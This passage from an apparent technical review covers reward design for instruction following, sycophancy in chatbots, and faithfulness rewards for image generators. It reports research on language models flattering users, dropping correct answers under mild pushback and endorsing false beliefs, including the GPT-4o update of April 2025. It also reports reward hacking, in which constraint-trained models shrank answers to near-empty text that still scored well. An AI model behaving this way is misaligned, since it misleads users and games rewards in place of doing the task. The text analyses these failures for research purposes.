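Pyatkin and colleagues had already tried balancing the constraint reward with a preference reward model. An answer that earned a positive constraint reward gained one point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval performance recovered to 31.6%, close to its original level, and the IFEval score was 86.1. But the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for the constraint reward alone, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints was lost. In this case the preference reward helped the model do what the user asked, because the constraint checks did not cover the main task.

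CALIF addresses the problem without a preference model or a judge. It relies on the fact that an answer such as "config" is very unlikely if one considers only the user's request. Yoon and colleagues measure this with the average log-probability that the original model assigns to each token of the answer, given the request without its constraints:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the request, y is the answer, |y| is its length in tokens and π_ref is the model before this training. When asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after each sentence, the original model gave an answer with an ℓ of −1.25, or a typical token probability of about 29%. The model trained on constraints alone gave a nearly empty answer with an ℓ of −5.05, or about 0.6%.

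Before training begins, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The log-probabilities of these answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits of an acceptable range. If v is the share of constraints met, the reward is usually:

| Log-probability of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, provided v is above zero |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

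An answer that meets every constraint receives a reward of 1 even if it ignores the question, and 1.1 if it addresses it. When several answers to a prompt meet every constraint, even this small bonus can lead GRPO to favour those that address the question.

The upper limit is needed because the most probable text is often repetitive. When the researchers simply rewarded higher probability in one small model, its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF's quality score was 4.01 with both limits, 3.51 without the upper limit, and 2.16 without the lower limit.

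A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept quality at 3.98 but raised the constraint score only from 22.22% to 23.00%, compared with 28.78% for CALIF.

CALIF's average gain in constraint scores was less than half that of the constraint reward alone, a tradeoff for keeping the answers useful. Its gains extended to three benchmarks that include requirements a program can't easily check. It beat the original models on 40 of 45 measurements, compared with 14 for the constraint reward alone.

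Training with a reward from a larger judge model produced better answers than CALIF in both models where the team tried it, but those answers met slightly fewer constraints. The comparison favours the judge on quality, because the judge used the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation. A fluent but wrong answer can also have a probability within CALIF's range, so the method depends on the original model answering reasonably well.

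### Constraints on sections and content

Another approach is to make the main task part of the checklist. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIFT-Bench, which has 784 tasks in which a model writes a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section of it. A program checks constraints such as word counts, while a language model judges whether the section covers the required content. The outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%, so a model can't score well by following the formatting rules but omitting the required content.

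In one task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must explain the tournament's origins and its importance to the sport. It must also be in German and use the English word "tournament" at least three times, which shows that automatically generated constraints don't always resemble what a user would want.

Tying constraints to sections shows where models fail. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with an outline but 0.71 on tasks where every constraint applied to the whole document. No model in the main comparison exceeded 0.85 on any set of these whole-document tasks, even though they had far fewer constraints. Earlier benchmarks apply all their constraints to the whole answer, so they would not have shown this difference.

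The team also released LIFT-Train, a training set that uses the same scoring method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on it and, separately, on IFTrain, the IFBench team's training data.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
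| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved results on the tests that resemble it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are the fairest comparison because neither training set was designed to match them. LIFT-Train did better on both, but it improved on the original model by less than one point. It avoided the damage that IFTrain caused but did little to improve instruction following in general. The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench is weaker evidence of improvement because the benchmark and the training reward use the same scoring method. The language model that judges content is also imperfect, with an F1 of 0.73 against human annotations.

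During training on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Some answers contained only the required words, and later ones included empty section headings. Training on LIFT-Train didn't cause this collapse, even when the team used only tasks without an outline, which look more like those in IFTrain. The two sets still cover different topics, but this result supports the team's view that checking content prevented the collapse.

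Faithfulness therefore requires answering what the user asked as well as satisfying constraints. Stable or rising IFEval scores after DPO are good evidence that preference tuning didn't make those models worse at following explicit rules about length, wording and format. But a model can pass all of IFEval's checks without answering a single question, so the scores can't rule out losses in other parts of faithfulness.

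## Sycophancy compared with unfaithful images

A chatbot can follow a prompt exactly and still fail the person who wrote it, for example by confirming a mistaken belief. Researchers often explain sycophancy much as they explain attractive images that ignore part of the prompt, by saying that people reward what pleases them and tuning makes it more common. Research on sycophancy also includes a mathematical account of how raters' bias enters a reward, and experiments on people who receive the flattery.

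### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They also gave up correct answers under mild pressure. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

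To test whether human votes encourage this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

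A second test used 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The crowd workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the test measures how well outsiders recognise a convincing falsehood rather than how much people enjoy agreement.

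Optimising for that reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. However, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

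Later work questioned whether the votes favour flattery as such, since a simple count of agreeable answers includes cases where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge the validity of each user's claim and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

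| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this advantage came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena.

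The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. Raters favored the agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment slightly favored the other answer, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer flattery. That seems fair for the averages, but the Arena figure is large, and it concerns the kind of personal question where flattery can do harm. These margins also don't separate agreement from other qualities of the answers, as the earlier regression was meant to do. The team didn't train any models on the votes, so the study can't show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

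Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can arise without human votes. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on such instructions for 20 values, and on opposite instructions. The models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the instructions promoted the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The gap is small, and the team had picked values likely to produce one, but it appeared for all 20.

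Information about the user had a larger effect, without any further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 chatbots tested, by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so a high rate is not inevitable.

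### When a learned reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out how biased the raters have to be for a reward model to favour agreement. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let y₁ be an answer that endorses the belief and y₀ one that corrects it, both drawn from the base model, and let P be the probability that raters choose y₁ over y₀. The bias is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

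B = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly, B equals the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones, so agreeing answers have the higher average reward if and only if B is above zero. If the fit is imperfect, they still have the higher average reward when B is large enough compared with the error.

Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still have a negative B. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, it is so bad that only 1% choose it. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all votes, but

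B = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) ≈ −0.09

In this case, weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer, but stronger optimisation could make it more common because, under the covariance theorem, the highest rewards count for more as optimisation gets stronger.

Raters with this bias may reward one answer for agreeing with a user and another for agreeing with a user who holds the opposite view. A dataset can therefore represent both sides of a debate equally and still teach a reward model to favour agreement with the user.

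Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because raters find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also vote on the responses. The large Arena margin on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, since Arena's users vote on responses to their own prompts. But on contested factual claims, the margin was smaller in Arena (7.8 points) than in HH-RLHF (9.8 points), and the datasets differ in many other ways.

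To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the team took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, but a reward that tracked accuracy would have scored them higher on nearly all.

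The researchers then split the prompts by which group of answers had scored higher and applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The test used answers from a different model than the one used to split the prompts, so the difference in reward carried over from one model's answers to another's.

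### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is zero if tuning wouldn't increase agreement anyway. Otherwise it is

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean weights e^(βr) of agreeing and correcting answers from the base model, and a larger β means stronger optimisation. If agreeing answers had the same share and weights as the images with a missing object in the earlier example, and β were 1, a penalty of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 would hold them at 30% instead of letting them rise to 39%.

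The penalty keeps the relative probabilities within each group as the original reward would have set them, so tuning still makes a clear correction more likely relative to a muddled one. The team proves that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one changes the tuned model least. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the base model already had.

A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the team also derives a version with one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own penalty. To use it, developers would need to identify which users are mistaken and which answers agree with them. Both are difficult because people often imply a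 belief without stating it, and tuning could exploit detection errors.

Penalizing one unwanted trait can also produce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change appeared when they trained the model without the penalty. Their experiment concerned length, but the agreement penalty has the same form, and a model that can no longer gain reward by agreeing might develop another pleasing trait instead. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring several traits in the tuned model's own answers, because tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect such a shift. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule it out.

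### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public chatbot began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

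Unlike an Arena vote, a thumbs rating concerns a single answer, but both are overall verdicts. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user found the answer accurate or comforting. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the new reward, so the episode is evidence that a mixture of rewards went wrong, with user ratings as a likely contributor.

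Before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

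The user trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the new reward also came from thumbs ratings. If users rated flattering answers highly, their preference for flattery would both distort the training and make the trial look successful.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems of personality, reliability or deception to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update.

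### How users respond to flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. The researchers first gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

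*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a related pattern in seven language models. When the models answered the user directly instead of evaluating the same post independently, their judgements of an action or opinion shifted towards endorsing the user or taking no position. A neutral reply may not help much, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

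The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum. They read either a reply saying they were in the right or one that agreed with the community. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

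The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Scenarios, tone varied (804 people) | Scenarios, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
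| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change. The messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict also provided some evidence beyond the rating scales. In these messages, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

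Telling participants that they were right raised their ratings of a reply's quality, but a warmer tone had no significant effect on those ratings or on participants' views of the conflict. Believing that a reply came from an AI lowered participants' trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgement.

The live chat is the most realistic experiment, but its comparison is the least balanced. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have disliked the critical chatbot because it condemned them unfairly. The scenario experiments partly answer this objection. In those experiments,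 the community had judged the poster to be wrong and the critical reply followed the community's reasoning, but participants still rated the sycophantic reply more highly.

No experiment included a balanced adviser, so the results don't show whether people would prefer flattery to tactful criticism. The higher ratings suggest that people would choose sycophantic answers in a direct comparison, but the team didn't test this because each participant saw only one kind of reply. The experiments measured participants' willingness to apologise or return but didn't track whether they later did.

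Results from other studies are less consistent. The Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral claims, and people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Those people were judging answers to someone else or to a question that mattered little to them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat were hearing about their own behaviour, which may explain why approval mattered more to them.

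### Training on warmer answers

Sycophancy can also increase when nobody has rewarded it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth also made them more sycophantic. The training answers came from a rewriting step meant to change only their tone. Its instructions were to add empathy, reassurance and a more personal style while preserving every factual detail, keeping additions short and using no emojis.

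The result suggests that a model can learn to agree with errors from examples that contain no additional errors, possibly because warmth and agreement often occur together in ordinary text, so training a model to be warmer also makes it agree more. The instructions also called for "validating their feelings", which is close to validating what a person believes, so tone wasn't the only thing that changed.

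Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did little to change participants' judgement when the content stayed the same. Tone is still a concern because training a model to sound warmer may change the content, and user ratings could miss that change.

### How far the parallel goes

A single overall judgment can favor both flattering answers and unfaithful images. Raters can see at once that a picture is attractive or that a message says the user did nothing wrong, but to find the fault they have to check the claim or compare the picture with a long prompt. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had spoken to the critical one.

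Preference tuning has also reduced each fault in some experiments. However, a sycophantic model adapts too much to the individual user, while an image generator that beautifies everything adapts too little and follows the average voter's taste instead. A reward model that never received the prompt could still favour pretty pictures, but it could not systematically favour agreement without information about the user's beliefs. This is why adding a profile of the user can make sycophancy worse. A generator that returns a pretty picture when the user wanted an ugly one already had that request in its prompt.

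Users are also better able to notice an unfaithful image than a sycophantic answer. People who asked for an ugly picture know what they asked for and can see what they got, whereas a person with a false belief lacks the information needed to recognise a sycophantic answer. Having people vote on results for their own prompts may therefore help with images, since they know best what they meant, but may make a language model more sycophantic if their mistakes influence the vote.

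Three requests show where unfaithfulness and sycophancy overlap:

| Request and result | Does it follow the request? | Is it sycophantic? | Can the user see the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for harsh criticism, gets praise | No | Yes, if the work has serious faults | Partly |
| Asks for praise, gets praise | Yes | Only if the praise misleads | Often not |
| Asks for an ugly picture, gets a pretty one | No | No | Yes |

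Suppose a writer asks for harsh criticism of a short story and the model calls it superb. The answer fails to follow the request even if the story is good, and the writer can see that the criticism is missing. If the story is weak, the answer is also sycophantic, and the writer may not be able to tell. Arena votes for harsh answers to prompts such as "Roast me" suggest that users don't always reward praise when they have asked for criticism. A model that follows the request too eagerly can also give a false answer by inventing faults in a good story.

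A model that praises a user who asks for praise is following the instruction faithfully. This is fine if the praise is for a birthday card, but it can be harmful if the user wants to hear that a business plan is sound before putting their savings into it. Both answers would get full marks on a test of faithfulness, so improving faithfulness won't reliably reduce sycophancy and could increase it when users ask for approval.

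The pretty picture is unfaithful, but it doesn't endorse a false belief or a bad decision. It also goes against the only preference the user has expressed, so calling it sycophantic would stretch the term to cover anything that people generally find attractive. The result is usually a wasted attempt, which the user can recognise and try to correct with another prompt. The mismatch is harder to notice when a prompt lists dozens of requirements and the user checks only a few.

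A reward can penalise a pretty but unfaithful picture, or unrequested praise, by comparing the output with the prompt. Penalising misleading praise that the user did request also requires a judgement about the work or plan being praised, which the prompt alone may not provide.

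## Scoring faithfulness and appeal separately

An image that leaves out part of the prompt can still earn a high preference reward if it is attractive. Developers can limit this by scoring faithfulness separately, usually with a checklist, and using the preference score for appeal. When they combine the two scores, they are also choosing how much each quality counts, even if they simply add them.

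### Adding scores on different scales

The most common method is a weighted sum:

R = w_pref · r_pref + w_faith · r_faith

Suppose a generator makes four images for one prompt. A preference model scores each at about 21, and each image's checklist score is the share of yes/no questions it passes. The preference and checklist scores each have a weight of 1.

| Image | Preference score | Checklist share | Raw sum | Sum after normalising each score |
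|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 21.9 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 0.5 | 21.6 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 21.7 | 0.13 |

Image 1 has a higher raw sum than image 4. A score's influence on the order depends on how much it varies between images. The checklist shares have a standard deviation of 0.21 and the preference scores 0.11, so the checklist has nearly twice the influence. The preference scores are much larger numbers, but this doesn't increase their influence, because adding 21 to every image's sum doesn't change the order. If the preference scores had varied by several points, appeal would have decided the order.

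*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, using GRPO's method of subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training uses the weighted sum of the normalised rewards, rescaled across the whole batch so that it doesn't grow as developers add rewards. In the example, normalising puts image 4 above image 1, although image 4 passes fewer than half as many questions.

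Neither order is correct in itself, because the order depends on the weights. A developer who normalises the scores and leaves both weights at 1 is still choosing to count one standard deviation of appeal as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness. Raising the checklist's weight to 1.84 would restore the original order.

Normalisation magnifies small differences, so the trade-off between faithfulness and appeal also changes from prompt to prompt. With checklist shares of 0.90, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.85, a five-percentage-point gap would count as much as the fifty-point gap does here.

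The argument for normalising scores before adding them is that normalising their sum can hide useful differences. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer faces two pass/fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, normalising the sum gives the answers −1 and 1 whether the other passes one test or both. Normalising each test separately and then adding the results gives −1 and 1 if the other answer passes one test, and −2 and 2 if it passes both.

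*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by using a majority vote. Four scoring models (HPS, PickScore, CLIP and an aesthetics predictor) each score two images, and DPO then trains the generator towards the image that the majority score higher. The paper compares this method with two ways of summing the scores, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. The table shows how often each tuned version beat the base model on three of the scores.

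| Method | HPS | CLIP | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% |
| Normalised sum | 84.3% | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 69.4% |

CLIP is the closest of these to a measure of faithfulness, and only the vote improved the CLIP score. But the same models supplied both the votes and the evaluation. The vote did better on CLIP than training on CLIP alone, which reached 57.9%, so its gain can't come only from avoiding differences in scale. Part of the gain comes from regularly updating the reference model, against which DPO measures change. Without those updates, the vote reached 60.9% on CLIP.

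Voting ignores the size of each difference, so three models that score the prettier image slightly higher can outvote one that detects a missing object in it.

### A checklist with dependencies

In their June study, Ban and colleagues used a checklist whose questions depend on one another. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, wrote the questions once for each prompt. For a red cat sitting on a blue chair, there are five:

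1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red?
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue?
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair?

Question 2 depends on question 1, question 4 on question 3, and question 5 on both 1 and 3. A judge model looks at the image and answers the questions that don't depend on others. If it answers no to one of them, every question that depends on it scores zero. The faithfulness score is the share of all questions answered yes.

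Suppose the generator draws a red dog on a blue chair. Only the two questions about the chair pass, so the score is 0.4. With an ordinary checklist, a judge might credit the missing cat with the dog's colour and position, which would raise the score to 0.8. Dependencies also give the main subjects more weight, because when a subject is missing, many questions about colour, number and position fail too. The training prompts had about 18 questions each.

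To choose a judge, the team had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash matched the person's yes/no answers 93.0% of the time. The team chose Qwen3.5-27B, which matched 91.9% and was easier to run during training. A judge that always answered yes would have been right about 70% of the time, so the share of failures each model detected is more informative than its overall accuracy. These two models detected 81–85% of the failures, while Qwen3-VL-32B detected only 49%. Training on Qwen3-VL-32B's answers would have rewarded many images for things they didn't contain.

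Dependencies between questions can magnify a judge's mistakes. One test used a prompt for the Hindu god Vishnu under a peepal tree. When Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions in one call, it marked the peepal tree as absent, so the questions about green leaves, dappled sunlight and bark failed too. When it answered them one at a time, it marked the tree, the leaves and the sunlight as present.

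The questions also vary with the model that writes them. The team had GPT-5.4 rewrite the checklists for 310 demanding prompts and scored 11 image generators again. The average scores had a correlation of 0.991 with the originals, but for individual prompts the correlation averaged only 0.67. The lower figure matters more for training, which compares images made from the same prompt.

### Training on the checklist and PickScore

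Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 1,250 steps with GDPO, giving equal weight to the checklist and PickScore. They then measured both rewards on prompts not used in training:

| Reward | Change in faithfulness | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Checklist and PickScore | +10.5% | +3.5% |

PickScore alone slightly reduced faithfulness, but adding it to the checklist raised faithfulness more than the checklist alone did. This may be because better-made pictures have clearer objects that are easier for the judge to recognise, but the team didn't test that explanation.

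A generator can also learn to exploit one judge's mistakes. The test with 310 demanding prompts gives some protection against this, because its images were judged by Gemini 3 Flash, not by the model used in training. The share of questions passed rose from 0.446 to 0.529 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.328 to 0.405 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. However, both tests use the same kind of checklist, so they could miss the same errors.

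Adding more preference rewards didn't have the same effect. Ban and colleagues trained both generators on a balanced sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the tuned models won only 38.2% of comparisons with the base model on SD3.5 and 51.0% on FLUX.1. They conclude that the sum amplified a bias towards aesthetics that all four rewards share. This is plausible, since averaging cancels errors only when they differ. But HPSv3 and ImageReward had each done badly on SD3.5 when used alone, so the poor result could also come from including two unsuitable rewards.

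DreamSync, a simpler method, achieved part of the same improvement. It generates eight images per prompt, discards those below the median on either the checklist or PickScore, and trains the generator to reproduce the most faithful of the rest. On the demanding prompts, it raised FLUX.1's score to 0.492, more than half of the combined method's gain, but SD3.5 reached only 0.351. A separate faithfulness score can therefore help without reinforcement learning, though less reliably.

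### What the parts of the checklist contribute

The June study also changed one part of the method at a time on SD3.5 and compared each variant with the full version. A figure below 50% means the variant lost more often than it won.

| Variant | Wins overall | Wins on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore dependencies between questions | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| Use the same 15 general questions for every prompt | 46.6% | 37.9% |
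| Replace PickScore with a checklist for appeal | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| Use one simple checklist for both qualities | 47.0% | 54.8% |

Questions written for each prompt clearly improve faithfulness, and dependencies appear to help a little. The versions that score appeal with a checklist are more faithful than the full method, but their images did slightly worse in the judge's overall assessment. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their method balances faithfulness and appeal rather than maximising faithfulness.

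They also compared GDPO with a raw sum of the same two rewards. GDPO won 51.3% of comparisons overall, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The raw sum won on faithfulness, by 57.2% to 42.8%. One would expect this if the checklist scores varied more than PickScore, as in the four-image example, because normalising would then shift influence from faithfulness to appeal. The result doesn't support their claim that GDPO gives a strictly better trade-off than a weighted sum.

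The faithfulness figures are less certain than the overall ones. The judge gave only an overall verdict, so the team inferred a faithfulness verdict by searching its written reasons for key phrases. That search was inconclusive in 30–40% of cases.

### Why faithfulness alone fails

In the October study, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the faithfulness checklist alone. The trained model won 36.6% of comparisons with the base model when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and 36.7% when GPT-5.4 was. Training had reduced detail and removed some of the requested style and scenery.

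An image's checklist score can't rise further once it passes every question, so a plain picture that clearly shows each object can get full marks. A requested style may account for only one question in 18, which could explain why the generator neglected it. Adding the Arena preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9% with Gemini as the judge.

Some measures of faithfulness actively discourage detail. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* explains the problem by dividing the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the prompt, I(v;t), and everything else. CLIP's score then behaves roughly like

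CLIP ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image shows all 4 and adds 5 more, so its score is 4 / √(4 × 9) ≈ 0.67. A richer image shows the same 4 and adds 12, which lowers its score to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. Both are equally faithful, but the formula penalises the second for its extra detail.

The team tested this by having a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generating images from both versions with SD3.5-Turbo. The average CLIP score, measured against the short prompts, fell from 0.340 for images made from the short prompts to 0.326 for those made from the detailed ones, while an aesthetics score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. But the added details may have made some images less faithful to the original prompt, which would justify part of the drop in CLIP score.

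Training on the faithfulness reward, CLIP, alone did much more damage. SD3.5-Turbo's score on GenEval, which tests how well a generator follows simple prompts, fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

As a remedy, the researchers propose the ICT score, which they train to stop rising once an image matches its prompt well enough. A separate HP score rates the image without the prompt, and the combined reward is the product of the two. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the version trained on the combined reward to the base model 67.3% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the version trained on ICT alone and 70.9% for the one trained on HP alone. Against a version trained on PickScore, they preferred the combined-reward version 71.4% of the time and the HP-only version 61.7%.

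The new scores, ICT and HP, reproduce the ranking in the training data every time, but that ranking automatically places an image from an expanded prompt above the others. On pairs that people had judged, ICT and HP matched the human choice in only about 65% of cases, while PickScore matched it in 75%.

### Constraints on strict prompts

A faithfulness checklist can also lead to clutter, because adding an object may help an image pass a question. In the example of toys formed from steam, the generator trained on preference and faithfulness together added a solid wooden horse. The October study therefore adds a constraint reward, the share of questions about unwanted content that an image passes.

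Some prompts invite additions, so Ban and colleagues apply this reward only when a language model has classed the prompt as strict. They normalise each reward across the whole batch and add them with equal weights:

R = z_pref + z_faith + g · z_constr

Here g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. Suppose an image has values of 1.5 for preference, −0.3 for faithfulness and −0.8 for constraints. Its total is 0.4 if the prompt is strict and 1.2 if it isn't.

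The training method, DiffusionNFT, turns this total into an advantage, A, and then into a weight:

weight = ½ + ½ · clip(A/5, −1, 1)

The clip function keeps its value between −1 and 1. Training moves the generator towards images with weights above one half and away from those below it.

Applying constraints to every prompt removed unwanted decoration, but it also removed harmless scenery and turned one background flat white. The gate prevents this only when the classifier correctly identifies which prompts are strict. The classifier missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict, leaving unwanted additions on those prompts unpenalised. It also called 120 prompts strict, including 20 that the researchers did not consider strict, and on those 20 the reward would restrict legitimate choices.

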